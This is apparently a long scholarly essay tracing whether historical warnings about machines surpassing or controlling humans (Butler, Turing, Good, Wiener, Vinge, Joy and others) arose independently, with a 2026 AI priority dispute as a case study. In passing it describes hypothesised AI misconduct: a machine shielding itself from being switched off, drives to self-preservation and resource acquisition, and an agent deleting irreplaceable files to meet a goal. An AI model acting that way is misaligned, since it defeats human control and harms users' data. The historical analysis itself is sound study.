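Nearly all of these problems arose in a September 2026 dispute about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For decades mathematicians had wondered whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed in a finite time, and there was a million-dollar prize for the answer. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours.

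About twelve hours before this announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced results on closely related problems, obtained with a great deal of help from AI models. They proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Buckmaster suspected that the two projects were not independent. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports his account that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and taken up the same method. The prize problem can be solved with or without an outside force, and he knew of almost nobody else trying to solve it with one, so he wrote that hearing the word "forced" was "a bright red flag". He and Alpöge had also been entering their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved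 a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying that he asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer. But he wrote that he did not know whether the company had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI denied using Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as telling reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." The company said it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved, and later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It said neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. OpenAI's Euler proof covers the case without an outside force, so it differs from the pair's Euler result. The two sides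 also disagree about their private talks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit but apologised for one remark.

On the test of contact, OpenAI's own account shows that the two projects were not wholly independent, because a rumour about the pair prompted the company to start. Hearing that someone has solved a problem is very different from learning how, but it is still useful because it suggests that the problem can be solved with the tools now available. This rumour was wrong, since the pair had not solved a prize problem.

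It is much harder to establish whether the pair's method reached OpenAI through Codex. OpenAI at first wrote that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later, Smithsonian Magazine reports, the company said it was impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way. That period includes 15 August, when the pair obtained their Euler result, but it doesn't cover everything they had entered earlier in the project. Outsiders can't check either statement because the relevant records belong to OpenAI. Much as in cryptomnesia, a model may use something from its training without being able to identify its source.

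Howlett reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, and this is Buckmaster's best argument. The similarity would be strong evidence of borrowing if hardly anyone would have tried an outside force without hearing about the pair's work. But OpenAI assigned different groups of agents to every version of the problem, with and without a force, so some would have tried this route anyway. The method also had a published source. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who by 2023 had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rougher force. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found this work there.

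A common source can therefore explain the resemblance without a leak, but it doesn't rule one out. A leak would be considerably more likely if the two proofs shared an arbitrary choice that isn't in the Spanish mathematicians' papers and that the problem doesn't require.

### A four-step scale

The six tests rarely all point in the same direction, so it is useful to sort cases by how good the evidence is:

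1. **Documented borrowing.** The later author acknowledges the source of the idea, or a letter, draft or planted detail shows where it came from.
2. **Probable borrowing.** The later author very likely had access, and the texts share odd details that would be surprising if she had not used it.
3. **Undetermined.** She could have had access, but the likeness is general or has another good explanation, or the records are missing.
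4. **Well-supported independence.** Dated records show that she had the idea before she had access, or access was practically impossible, and nothing in her text suggests otherwise.

Keller's story belongs on the first step because she accepted that somebody had read her the original, even though she may have been innocent of deliberate copying. Harrison's song belongs on the second. Leibniz belongs on the fourth, as do Church and Turing. Newman's letters help to show that Church and Turing reached their 1936 proofs separately.

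Different parts of the Navier–Stokes dispute belong at different places on the scale. OpenAI's decision to start work is on the first step, because the company acknowledged that a rumour prompted it. Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is also on the first step, because Buckmaster acknowledged it. It has not been determined whether OpenAI's system got any part of the method from Buckmaster and Alpöge. Warnings about machines may also need a separate place on the scale for each component claim.

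Many cases will probably fall on the third step, because most people leave no dated notebooks and a lack of evidence for borrowing is not enough to move a case to the fourth. A case can still move if new documents appear. Before anyone published Leibniz's notebooks, a fair-minded reader who knew about his visit to London might have placed him on the third step or even the second.

### The burden of proof

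Scientists have become less inclined to suspect each other of theft. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined the 264 multiples he had collected and found that 92% of those from before 1700 had led to serious disputes over credit. The figure was 72% for the eighteenth century, 59% for the second half of the nineteenth and 33% for the first half of the twentieth. Merton thought scientists had come to expect rivals and so were less likely to assume that a parallel discovery was borrowed. Part of the decline may be an illusion, because historians are more likely to have missed an early multiple if nobody fought over it.

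Under Merton's theory, the burden of proof would fall on whoever alleges borrowing, because if every discovery is potentially a multiple, it is not suspicious for two people to make the same one. This presumption is reasonable for specialists working on one well-defined problem. It is much less reasonable for an idea that has been in novels, films and newspapers for decades, since most people get most of their ideas from other people. The odds of borrowing, before any test, should therefore depend on how widely the idea was circulating when the later author took it up.

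The burden of proof also depends on the claim. An accusation of plagiarism can ruin a career, so the accuser should have to show that copying took place, and an undetermined case should end in acquittal. But acquittal does not establish that the accused worked independently. In 1712 the Royal Society had no good grounds for convicting Leibniz, but a mathematician who had seen only the public evidence could not justifiably cite him as independent confirmation of Newton either.

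The same applies to warnings about machines. People who argue that the warnings are sound because their authors reached them separately need to show that they did, and people who dismiss an author as merely repeating transhumanists need to show that she got the idea from them. If the evidence doesn't settle where she got it, neither side has shown what it needs to.

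## Warnings from 1863 to 1970 tested for independence

Seven authors wrote about machines surpassing or displacing people between 1863 and 1970 and left enough evidence to test for borrowing. Samuel Butler, Alfred Marshall and George Eliot were Victorians who imagined machines that could reproduce, and they read many of the same books. Alan Turing, I. J. Good, Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann worked on the theory of computing or its early machines, and most of them knew and talked to each other. A missing citation is therefore poor evidence that an author reached an idea independently.

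### Butler, Marshall and Eliot

By the early 1860s, educated people could have met both halves of Butler's idea without reading Butler. The narrator of Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844) marvels at the "machines making machines" in industrial Manchester. In July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection to readers of *The Atlantic* by imagining boats that could breed. In *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines, Taylor and Dorin think Gray may have been the first to compare, in print, biological evolution with the development of technology.

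Butler combined the two halves in 1863, but at first hardly anyone in England could have borrowed the result, because he published it in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the pseudonym Cellarius. The London journal *The Reasoner* printed an expanded version in July 1865, and *Erewhon* followed in 1872.

In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, a young Cambridge mathematician who later helped found modern economics, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to the Grote Club, a discussion society. He imagined a machine full of wheels. When two wheels turned together, the machine would join them with a band, and each repetition would tighten the band, so the machine would learn to associate things that happened together. He added that it might make others like itself, with small variations on which natural selection could work. He thought a very powerful one might dig its own coal and discover laws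 that people had not found.

Marshall gave no warning. He wanted to know how much of the mind a mechanism could explain, and he thought evolved machines might acquire sympathy and moral character. He made only one of the component claims, that machines may surpass people.

Marshall could have read Butler's essay in *The Reasoner*. Both men had belonged to St John's College, Cambridge, although Butler sailed for New Zealand before Marshall arrived. But Marshall himself referred to a different source, comparing his self-reproducing machine to "Paley's watch", an example from William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802). Taylor and Dorin trace his other ideas to the psychologist Alexander Bain, the philosopher Herbert Spencer and the computing pioneer Charles Babbage. Everything in the paper can be explained without Butler's influence. Without a dated note or letter to settle the question, though,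 the pair stays on the third step of the scale, undetermined.

Lists of warnings also leave out people like Marshall, who thought hard about intelligent machines that reproduce and saw no danger in them. We know this mainly because he became famous for other work and the historian Tiziano Raffaelli published his early papers in 1994.

Eliot's case is more contentious because Butler thought she had "cribbed" *Erewhon* in her 1879 chapter. He made the charge in his notebooks and in a letter of June 1880. His friend Eliza Savage may have given him the idea in a letter of September 1879.

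Taylor and Dorin answer that Eliot could have reached the idea without Butler. She had read *On the Origin of Species* within days of its publication, had been close to Spencer since the early 1850s, and later befriended the Darwins. In 1877 her partner, George Henry Lewes, published a discussion of whether animals are machines. Marshall's paper strengthens this answer. If he combined reproducing machines with natural selection in 1867 without Butler's help, Eliot's use of the same combination twelve years later is weak evidence of copying.

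Butler and Eliot also both expected human bodies to decay as machines took over the work. Butler feared that the body might become "purely rudimentary", and Eliot's narrator expects people to turn "pale, pulpy, and cretinous". The similarity is less surprising because many Victorians believed that an unused organ withers, and H. G. Wells gave his Martians shrunken bodies in 1898.

Butler and Eliot also differ on how machines reproduce. Butler's machines reproduce collectively, since other machines build them, and he compared this to bees helping flowers to breed. Eliot's machine reproduces by "fission or budding", like a microbe. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on Eliot's chapter, Small (2020) reports the critic Ian Duncan's view that this came from an older theory that living matter is continuous with minerals. Eliot also had a real machine in mind, an automatic balance at the Bank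 of England that weighed gold coins and picked out the light ones.

Eliot's title, "Shadows of the Coming Race", points to another source, Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871). Small considers the debt evident. But Bulwer-Lytton's superior race are people who live underground and keep automata as servants. Eliot could have taken the fear of being superseded from the novel, but hardly the idea that machines would supersede us.

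George Eliot's chapter "Shadows of the Coming Race" may also draw on Butler. *Erewhon* first appeared anonymously, and many readers took it for Bulwer-Lytton's sequel to *The Coming Race*. When Butler's name came out two months later, sales fell by 90%. Bulwer-Lytton was a friend of Eliot's, so she had very probably heard of the book. Small reads her chapter as a parody of the way people wrote about the future, and *Erewhon* was an obvious target. Taylor and Dorin concede in a note that an implicit reference to *Erewhon* is possible, "and perhaps likely".

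Eliot probably borrowed the idea, though this is not very certain. The borrowing need not have been plagiarism, because an author who alludes to a well-known book may expect readers to notice. When asked where his ideas came from, Eliot's narrator says they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs".

Marshall and Eliot are a clearer case, with good evidence that they wrote independently. She could not have read his paper, which stayed unpublished for more than a century. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick belonged to the Grote Club and later knew Eliot, so she might have heard about the paper through him, but there is no sign that she did. Still, the pair offers limited support for the argument from independence, because they share the claim that machines may surpass people, and neither was giving a sincere warning.

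### Turing and *Erewhon*

In 1951, Turing said that people should expect machines to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". He had also listed the novel's chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think.

Turing had probably known *Erewhon* for about twenty years when he cited it in public. His mother wrote in her 1959 biography that he was particularly fond of the novel in his late teens, and that it had possibly set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. She was writing after he had cited it, which may have influenced her memory. But if she was right about when he read it, he came across the idea of machines taking control years before he wrote anything about computing.

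Other people also connected Butler with computers. In June 1949, after *The Times* printed Turing's remark that a machine might write sonnets, a Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, wrote to the paper that people might have to guard against hostile machines, as Butler's Erewhonians did. From then on, anyone in Britain who read the letters page could have seen Butler's idea applied to real computers.

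Only the claim that machines may take control therefore belongs on the first step, documented borrowing. In a 1948 report, Turing had already discussed people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, without mentioning Butler. Turing also had reasons of his own for the claim about control. Butler had argued from Darwin's theory and the rapid improvement of Victorian machinery. Turing had proved in 1936 that a single machine could carry out any computation for which somebody could write instructions, and he had worked out how such a machine might learn from experience, as a child does.

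Turing gave his warning in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme that followed each talk with a panel discussion. Max Newman, a regular on the panel, had worked with both Turing and Good during the war. Turing's other talk that year was broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme. According to Jones, in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, four other leading figures of British computing spoke in the same series. It would be hard to show that someone in British computing from 1951 on had no access to Turing's view.

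### Good and the intelligence explosion

Good had better access to Turing than almost anyone. He joined Turing's codebreaking section at Bletchley Park in 1941, and later recalled that they had talked during the war about how a machine might play chess. Jack Copeland's introduction to *The Essential Turing* (2004) quotes Good's judgment that Britain might have lost the war without Turing. They were still discussing chess machines in 1950, when Good began his remarks in the *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* by agreeing with Turing.

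Yet Good did not cite Turing when he wrote about machines that design better machines. He first set out the idea in full in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which IBM printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The printed version lists 25 references, none to Turing or Butler. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, lists more than a hundred, none to Butler, Turing, Wiener or von Neumann. It cites three works for the intelligence explosion, all by Good.

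The earliest of the three is a book review, *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951). Good wrote that a machine would probably cross the threshold between man's intellectual inferior and superior if it "could do its own programming". The review shows what he thought in the year of Turing's broadcasts, but it cannot prove independence, because the two men had been talking for a decade. Both were also responding to Hartree, a physicist who had insisted in public that computers can do only what people instruct them to do. Turing discussed Hartree's book in his 1950 paper, and Good reviewed it a year later.

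A missing citation is usually weak evidence of independence, but Good's not crediting Turing with the idea of an intelligence explosion deserves more weight because he gave credit so freely. In the 1965 paper he credited Newman with a private remark from 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as rough paper. In the IBM lecture he named the colleague who had told him about simulating animals with very few nerve cells. In his 1953 paper on estimating how common different species are, which he cited in 1965, he credited Turing with the central formula. If Good had remembered getting the idea of the explosion from Turing, he would probably have said so.

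The shared wording, however, suggests that the warnings were not independent. In his 1950 paper, Turing compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, where an idea from outside causes a small disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing, and Turing asked whether an idea could have that effect in a machine. In 1959 Good predicted an "explosion" and wrote that a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was near "the critical size". Von Neumann had used the terms "critical size" and "explosive" in his 1949 lectures on automata.

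Three authors used the same unusual comparison, to a nuclear chain reaction, within ten years, but each could have thought of it separately. After the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, the chain reaction was the world's most famous example of a process that feeds on itself. The shared comparison is therefore weaker evidence of copying than an invented telephone subscriber appearing in two directories would be.

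The evidence does not settle whether Good took the idea of self-improvement from Turing, as a rough calculation shows. If their long acquaintance makes borrowing as likely as not, the odds start at 1 to 1. If the nuclear comparison would appear in 30% of borrowed treatments of the idea and 10% of independent ones, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the odds of borrowing rise to 3 to 1. If Good would have credited Turing in three out of four cases of borrowing, his silence would occur in a quarter of borrowed cases and all independent ones. That ratio of 0.25 lowers the odds to 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43%. Other reasonable figures would move the answer somewhat in either direction.

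Good may also have drawn on sources other than Turing. In 1952 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a machine that could build copies of itself and, because it could learn, make other machines better suited to their surroundings. Good also cited a chapter by von Neumann in *Automata Studies*, a 1956 collection that included an essay by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby on amplifying intelligence. Good wrote that the point about an explosion seldom came up "outside of science fiction", and he mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not say when he had read the story, but if it was before 1958, fiction may have given him the idea that machines could design their successors.

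Good gave a short argument for why an intelligence explosion could happen outside fiction. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

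The argument was not obvious to everyone in the field. B. V. Bowden, another British computing expert, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that a machine at double the cost might be ultraintelligent, and took Bowden's remark as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. If such people can overlook it, a later author who states the whole argument is more likely to have got it from Good, directly or indirectly.

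Good probably absorbed the more general claim that machines may surpass people from Turing's circle, and perhaps influenced Turing in return. He had spent years in that group, which discussed machine intelligence, and people rarely think of crediting anyone for so broad an idea.

In his 1970 paper, Good wrote that "some people" had suggested switching off the power to stop a machine from taking over. Turing had suggested this on the radio in 1951, but it is the first thing that would occur to most people, so the similarity is weak evidence that Good borrowed the idea from him.

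Good also echoes Eliot. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints a passage in which he imagined a society of machines carrying on after people had died out. If the machines were not conscious, it would be "a zombie world", complex but pointless. He thought this would still be better than a society in which most people lived in misery, since its value would be zero rather than negative. Eliot's narrator had described a planet of unconscious machines that hold mute discussions, with nobody left "even to enjoy the silence". Good may have read Eliot, but he could have reached the idea independently. He had published an essay in 1962 on whether an android could feel pain, and anyone who doubts that machines are conscious and imagines them outliving people will arrive at much the same picture.

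### Wiener's route to the warning

Wiener was as well connected as Good. He visited England in 1947 and, as he recalled in *Cybernetics* (1948), discussed the basic ideas of his new science with Turing. In the United States, he had worked alongside von Neumann, and from 1946 they attended the same series of conferences on feedback in machines and living things. He also talked to Good, who reported Wiener's claim that a 1943 paper on nerve cells by McCulloch and Walter Pitts was based on Wiener's unpublished work.

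Turing, Good, Wiener and von Neumann make six pairs. There is evidence of personal contact in five of them, including Turing and von Neumann, who had known each other at Princeton in the 1930s. The exception is Good and von Neumann, though Good had read von Neumann's work.

Like Turing, Wiener named Butler, complaining early in his 1960 article in *Science* that people had dismissed Butler's predictions that machines might take control of mankind. He added that the machines of Butler's time had supplied only power, whereas modern ones could do some thinking, which made them more dangerous. Wiener evidently took the predictions seriously, although Butler had told Darwin that they were absurd.

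This does not show that Wiener got the worry from Butler, because he may have looked for predecessors afterwards. He had been writing about the danger for at least eleven years. In 1949 he drafted an article for *The New York Times*, which the newspaper did not publish until 2013, warning that the more independence people give to machines that learn, the more those machines may defy them. He wrote the draft two years after talking with Turing and two years before Turing predicted that machines would take control. Wiener could have got his worry about losing control from Butler, Turing or both, but the evidence does not show whether he did.

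Wiener's other main claim, that a machine may carry out its instructions in ways nobody wanted, is easier to trace because he was the only one of these authors to make it. He repeatedly illustrated it with old stories. Besides "The Monkey's Paw", he used the *Arabian Nights* tale of a fisherman who lets a murderous jinni out of a bottle, and Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. These stories already contain the idea that a wish can come true in a disastrous form. Jack Williamson had applied a similar idea to robots in 1947, but there is no sign that Wiener had read him.

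Wiener took the engineering from his wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns, not from the stories. In 1943 he and two colleagues argued that a machine has a purpose, in a useful sense, if it measures the difference between its present state and a goal and acts to reduce it. A thermostat does this with temperature. Such a machine reduces the difference it measures, whether or not that is what its owner cares about, so a thermostat beside a draughty window will overheat the rest of the house. If the machine is powerful and works too fast for anyone to intervene, a small mistake in its goal can do great harm.

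Wiener's argument, unlike Turing's and Good's, doesn't depend on machines becoming cleverer than people. Showing that machines will never be good at designing machines wouldn't weaken it. He therefore had separate evidence for the broad conclusion that people may lose control, though he shared friends and reading with the others.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the draughts program that Wiener used as an example. Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article appeared, and called his reply a refutation.

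Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will of its own. He held that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or derived from them by the programmer's rules. He accepted that a program might one day change its own rules, and even that one machine might design and build a better one, but he insisted that machines would do these things only after somebody had told them how.

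Samuel's reply misses much of Wiener's point, because a machine without a will can still carry out a bad instruction. In "The Monkey's Paw" the trouble comes from a wish that the paw grants. His argument is stronger against the idea that machines will rebel, which Wiener's talk of defiance had encouraged.

The exchange matters for tracing the idea because it was so public. *Science* was one of the most widely read scientific journals in the world, and within five months it had printed both the warning and an expert's objections. Samuel's reply also raised the possibility of machines building better machines with those readers, five years before Good's best-known paper. Samuel may have heard of Good's lecture, since it was given to an audience from his own employer, which also printed the report. Good listed two of Samuel's papers on the draughts program in his 1965 references. It is unsafe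 to assume that a computer scientist who took up the worry after 1960 had never read Wiener.

### Von Neumann and the "singularity"

Histories of the AI control concern often include von Neumann because of a remark that his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

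The word "singularity" later became attached to superhuman AI, but Ulam's report does not apply it to intelligent machines. As Taylor and Dorin note, it referred to the accelerating pace of technology. Von Neumann's 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?" fits this reading, since his main worries there were nuclear weapons and deliberate changes to the climate. The evidence is also thin, because Ulam published the remark after von Neumann's death and did not date the conversation. The remark contains none of the component claims, so it is not enough to count von Neumann as a witness.

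Von Neumann's work on self-reproducing automata is more relevant, as a possible source for Good. Von Neumann had built on Turing's universal machine, and in a 1948 lecture he described automata that build others more complex than themselves. The lecture was printed in 1951, so Good could have read it before his own lecture at IBM. Von Neumann's 1949 lectures, which used the word "explosive", were not published until 1966, but people who attended them could have passed the word on. The von Neumann chapter that Good cited in 1959 is about building reliable machines from unreliable parts. It is therefore also undetermined whether Good reached the idea of self-improvement independently of von Neumann.

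### The early verdicts

Among the authors who believed what they wrote, no pair reaches the fourth step on a claim that both made. Only Good stated the self-improvement argument in full, and only Wiener warned about literal obedience. Several supported the claim that machines may take control, but Turing and Wiener both named Butler, who had meant it as a joke, when they discussed it.

Each pair in the table lists the earlier author first, except for Turing and Wiener, who could have influenced each other. The last column gives the confidence in each verdict. High confidence in "undetermined" means the known evidence clearly does not settle the question.

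| Pair | Component claim shared | Contact | Citation | Place on the scale | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Marshall | Machines may surpass people | Same college at different times | None; Marshall names Paley | Undetermined | Moderate; leans towards independence |
| Butler and Eliot | Machines may displace people | None known | None; the title alludes to Bulwer-Lytton | Probable borrowing | Low |
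| Marshall and Eliot | Machines may surpass people | None known; both knew Sidgwick | None | Well-supported independence | Fairly high |
| Butler and Turing | Machines may take control | Impossible | *Erewhon*, in 1950 and 1951 | Documented borrowing | High |
| Turing and Good | Machines may surpass people | Colleagues from 1941 | None in 1959 or 1965 | Probable borrowing | Moderate |
| Turing and Good | Improvement may feed on itself | Colleagues from 1941 | None; Good cites his own work | Undetermined | High |
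| Von Neumann and Good | Improvement may feed on itself, though von Neumann spoke only of complexity | None known | Yes, but on reliability | Undetermined | Moderate |
| Butler and Wiener | Machines may take control | None known | Butler's predictions, in 1960 | Undetermined | Moderate; leans towards borrowing |
| Turing and Wiener | People may lose control | Met in 1947 | None known for this claim | Undetermined | High |
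| Wiener and Good | People should give machines the right aim | Had talked by 1959 | Yes, but on nerve cells | Undetermined | Moderate |

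## Warnings since 1970 from outside transhumanist circles tested for independence

Good's argument about machines that design better machines reached the transhumanist network in the 1990s, so a historian can check whether those who gave later warnings had contact with the people who introduced it there. A warning counts as independent of the network if its author stated the AI control concern before meeting any of those people or reading their work. Few of the usual candidates meet this test, though several contributed evidence of their own.

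### From Good to the extropian list

Julius Lukasiewicz, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, was borrowing from Good by 1974. Muehlhauser lists him for the idea that people can't predict what will follow the creation of an ultraintelligent machine. But the quoted passage begins by saying that human survival may depend on the "early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". That is the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper with "may" added, too close a match to be a coincidence.

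Vernor Vinge openly borrowed Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), quoting it at length and then complaining that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge wrote that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The complaint is fair to Good's 1965 paper but not to his 1970 one, in which the machine protects itself from being switched off, so Vinge had apparently not read the later paper. He took the claim about self-improvement from Good, but he may have worked out for himself that people could not keep such a machine confined. He presented the claim about confinement as a reply to Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about nanotechnology and thought that confinement could work.

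Yudkowsky has recalled discovering the singularity at sixteen in a book by Vinge. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper from his institute by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits Good with the intelligence explosion and cites Vinge and Kurzweil for the word "singularity". Bostrom was posting to the extropian list by 1996. The list's archive is a good record of who discussed what, but its first five years are closed. Muehlhauser wrote that subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions from before 1998 private. A commenter then found messages from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive.

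The people in this chain also coined terms that help with dating, and an author who uses them has encountered the chain's ideas somewhere. "Ultraintelligent" goes back to Good in the 1960s, "Friendly AI" to Yudkowsky around 2000 and the paper-clip machine to Bostrom in 2003. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give a machine "drives" to preserve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom developed this into "instrumental convergence", as Burden and colleagues recount.

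Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was a second source of the network's ideas. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he argued from competition rather than self-improvement. He thought machines only as clever as people would already have "enormous advantages" over them. He still wanted to build such machines, because a more capable civilisation would be better at surviving asteroids and plagues. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought similar ideas to a much larger audience. Someone who had never heard of Good could therefore still have got the fear of displacement from the network.

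### Weld and Etzioni's software agents

The best candidate for a warning from outside transhumanist circles is *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), a conference paper by two computer scientists at the University of Washington. Weld and Etzioni asked how to stop a software agent from doing harm while it obeys an order. They imagined an agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and succeeds only by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape. This is the component claim that a machine may carry out its instructions in ways its makers did not want.

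Weld and Etzioni drew their evidence from their own field. A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that makes a stated goal true, and it ignores anything the goal leaves out. Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of instruction. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids any action that would make a protected condition false if it was true at the start, and it overrides the user's orders. A "restore" constraint requires the agent to tidy up afterwards, but the user's orders override it. To enforce dont-disturb constraints, the program checks each action before adding it to the plan. If the action would break a constraint, the program looks for a way to avoid this, such as copying a file to tape before deleting it, and rejects the action if it finds none.

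Contact with the network looks unlikely. The paper has about thirty references, none of them to Wiener, Good, Vinge or Moravec. It cites a book by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, but that book is about how much computing it takes to make good decisions. The university, the US Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation funded the work. Yudkowsky was fourteen and Bostrom had published nothing on the subject, so neither can have been the source.

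Weld and Etzioni did have a source, though. They credited the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov and named his First Law of Robotics (1942), which forbids a robot to harm a human being, in their title. Yudkowsky's institute also knew Asimov's stories, and it campaigned against relying on his laws when the film *I, Robot* came out in 2004. The two groups drew opposite lessons from Asimov, but they share him as a source for this claim. Even in fiction, the theme had few originators. Asimov's first statement of the laws and Williamson's *With Folded Hands* both appeared in the magazine *Astounding* under the editor John W. Campbell.

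The paper also covers only a small part of the concern. Weld and Etzioni did not predict that machines would surpass people or resist being switched off, and they noted that the robot brains in Asimov's stories were out of reach. In 2016 Etzioni published an article denying that experts considered superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. Anyone who cites him as independent support for the claim about instructions should also note that he disagreed with the claim about takeover.

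### Bill Joy's reading

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was an outsider to transhumanism when he warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that robots might replace the human species. The origin of his worry is unusually easy to trace, because he dated it to the day in autumn 1998 when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, and Joy then found Moravec's latest book, which predicts that robots will succeed humans. Joy also quoted George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a history that takes its title from Butler's 1863 article.

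Joy had also mostly forgotten an earlier warning, in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. He had read the book in the mid-1980s and remembered that it made him feel good about the future. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed to find a long section on dangers. If he had not reread it, he could have left Drexler's warnings out of his account in good faith.

He did add evidence. Colleagues had persuaded him that circuits built from single molecules would keep computers improving for another thirty years, so that by 2030 they might be a million times as powerful. He also knew from his own career how hard it is to make even simple software reliable, and he doubted that people would do better with robots. That experience owed nothing to Kurzweil or Moravec, but it supports the claim that designers make mistakes, not that machines will surpass people.

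The passage that troubled Joy most was one Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and murderer known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski argued that people would drift into such dependence on machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Butler had made nearly the same point in 1863. Both also wrote of people becoming domestic animals, owned by machines in Butler's version and by a human elite in Kaczynski's. It is unclear whether Kaczynski reached these ideas independently. He lived alone in a cabin in Montana, but he was well read, and Butler's *Erewhon* was never hard to find.

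### Three surveys of catastrophe

The philosopher John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner each wrote a book about threats to humanity, but none of them worked on AI. An author who surveys a dozen possible disasters has to take most of them from specialists, so it is natural to presume that all three borrowed their warnings about AI.

Leslie's book came out in 1996. *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999), a summary of his views, lists the danger of computers replacing humans entirely, "as some people think would be desirable". He had evidently come across people who welcomed the prospect, the best known of whom was Moravec. Leslie probably got the idea from that side of the debate but considered it a danger. His influence on the network is easier to show, since Bostrom worked on Leslie's "doomsday argument", a statistical case for expecting humanity to end soon,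 and Joy quoted Leslie's estimate that the risk of extinction was at least 30%.

Rees had read the network's authors by 2003, when he published *Our Final Century*. He discussed Vinge and Kurzweil but, as Burden and colleagues report, placed them "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He also compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. On this component claim, Rees was therefore a sceptical reader in 2003, and a list that gives only his name and his book's subtitle would mislead.

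Posner's warning came last, in 2004. He had become interested in catastrophes while reviewing Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, which is about an engineered plague, and he discussed Rees's book in his own. By then Joy's article had been famous for four years. Posner was an expert in weighing costs and benefits, not in machines. His case is useful for judging whether a careful outsider found the danger worth guarding against, but much less useful for judging how often people think of it unprompted.

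These books were later used to support one another. Bostrom (2009) wrote that recent years had produced "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival or potential. The books were by Leslie, Rees and Posner, and the paper was his own. These authors read one another, so the four works are not independent estimates.

### Stuart Russell

By the early 2000s, the chain of influence had reached university computer science. *The End of the World*, an AI professor's web page, says computer scientists have a responsibility to learn about such threats, and recommends Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil. Russell, the most eminent AI researcher to take up the concern before 2015, encountered the same literature while writing the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig.

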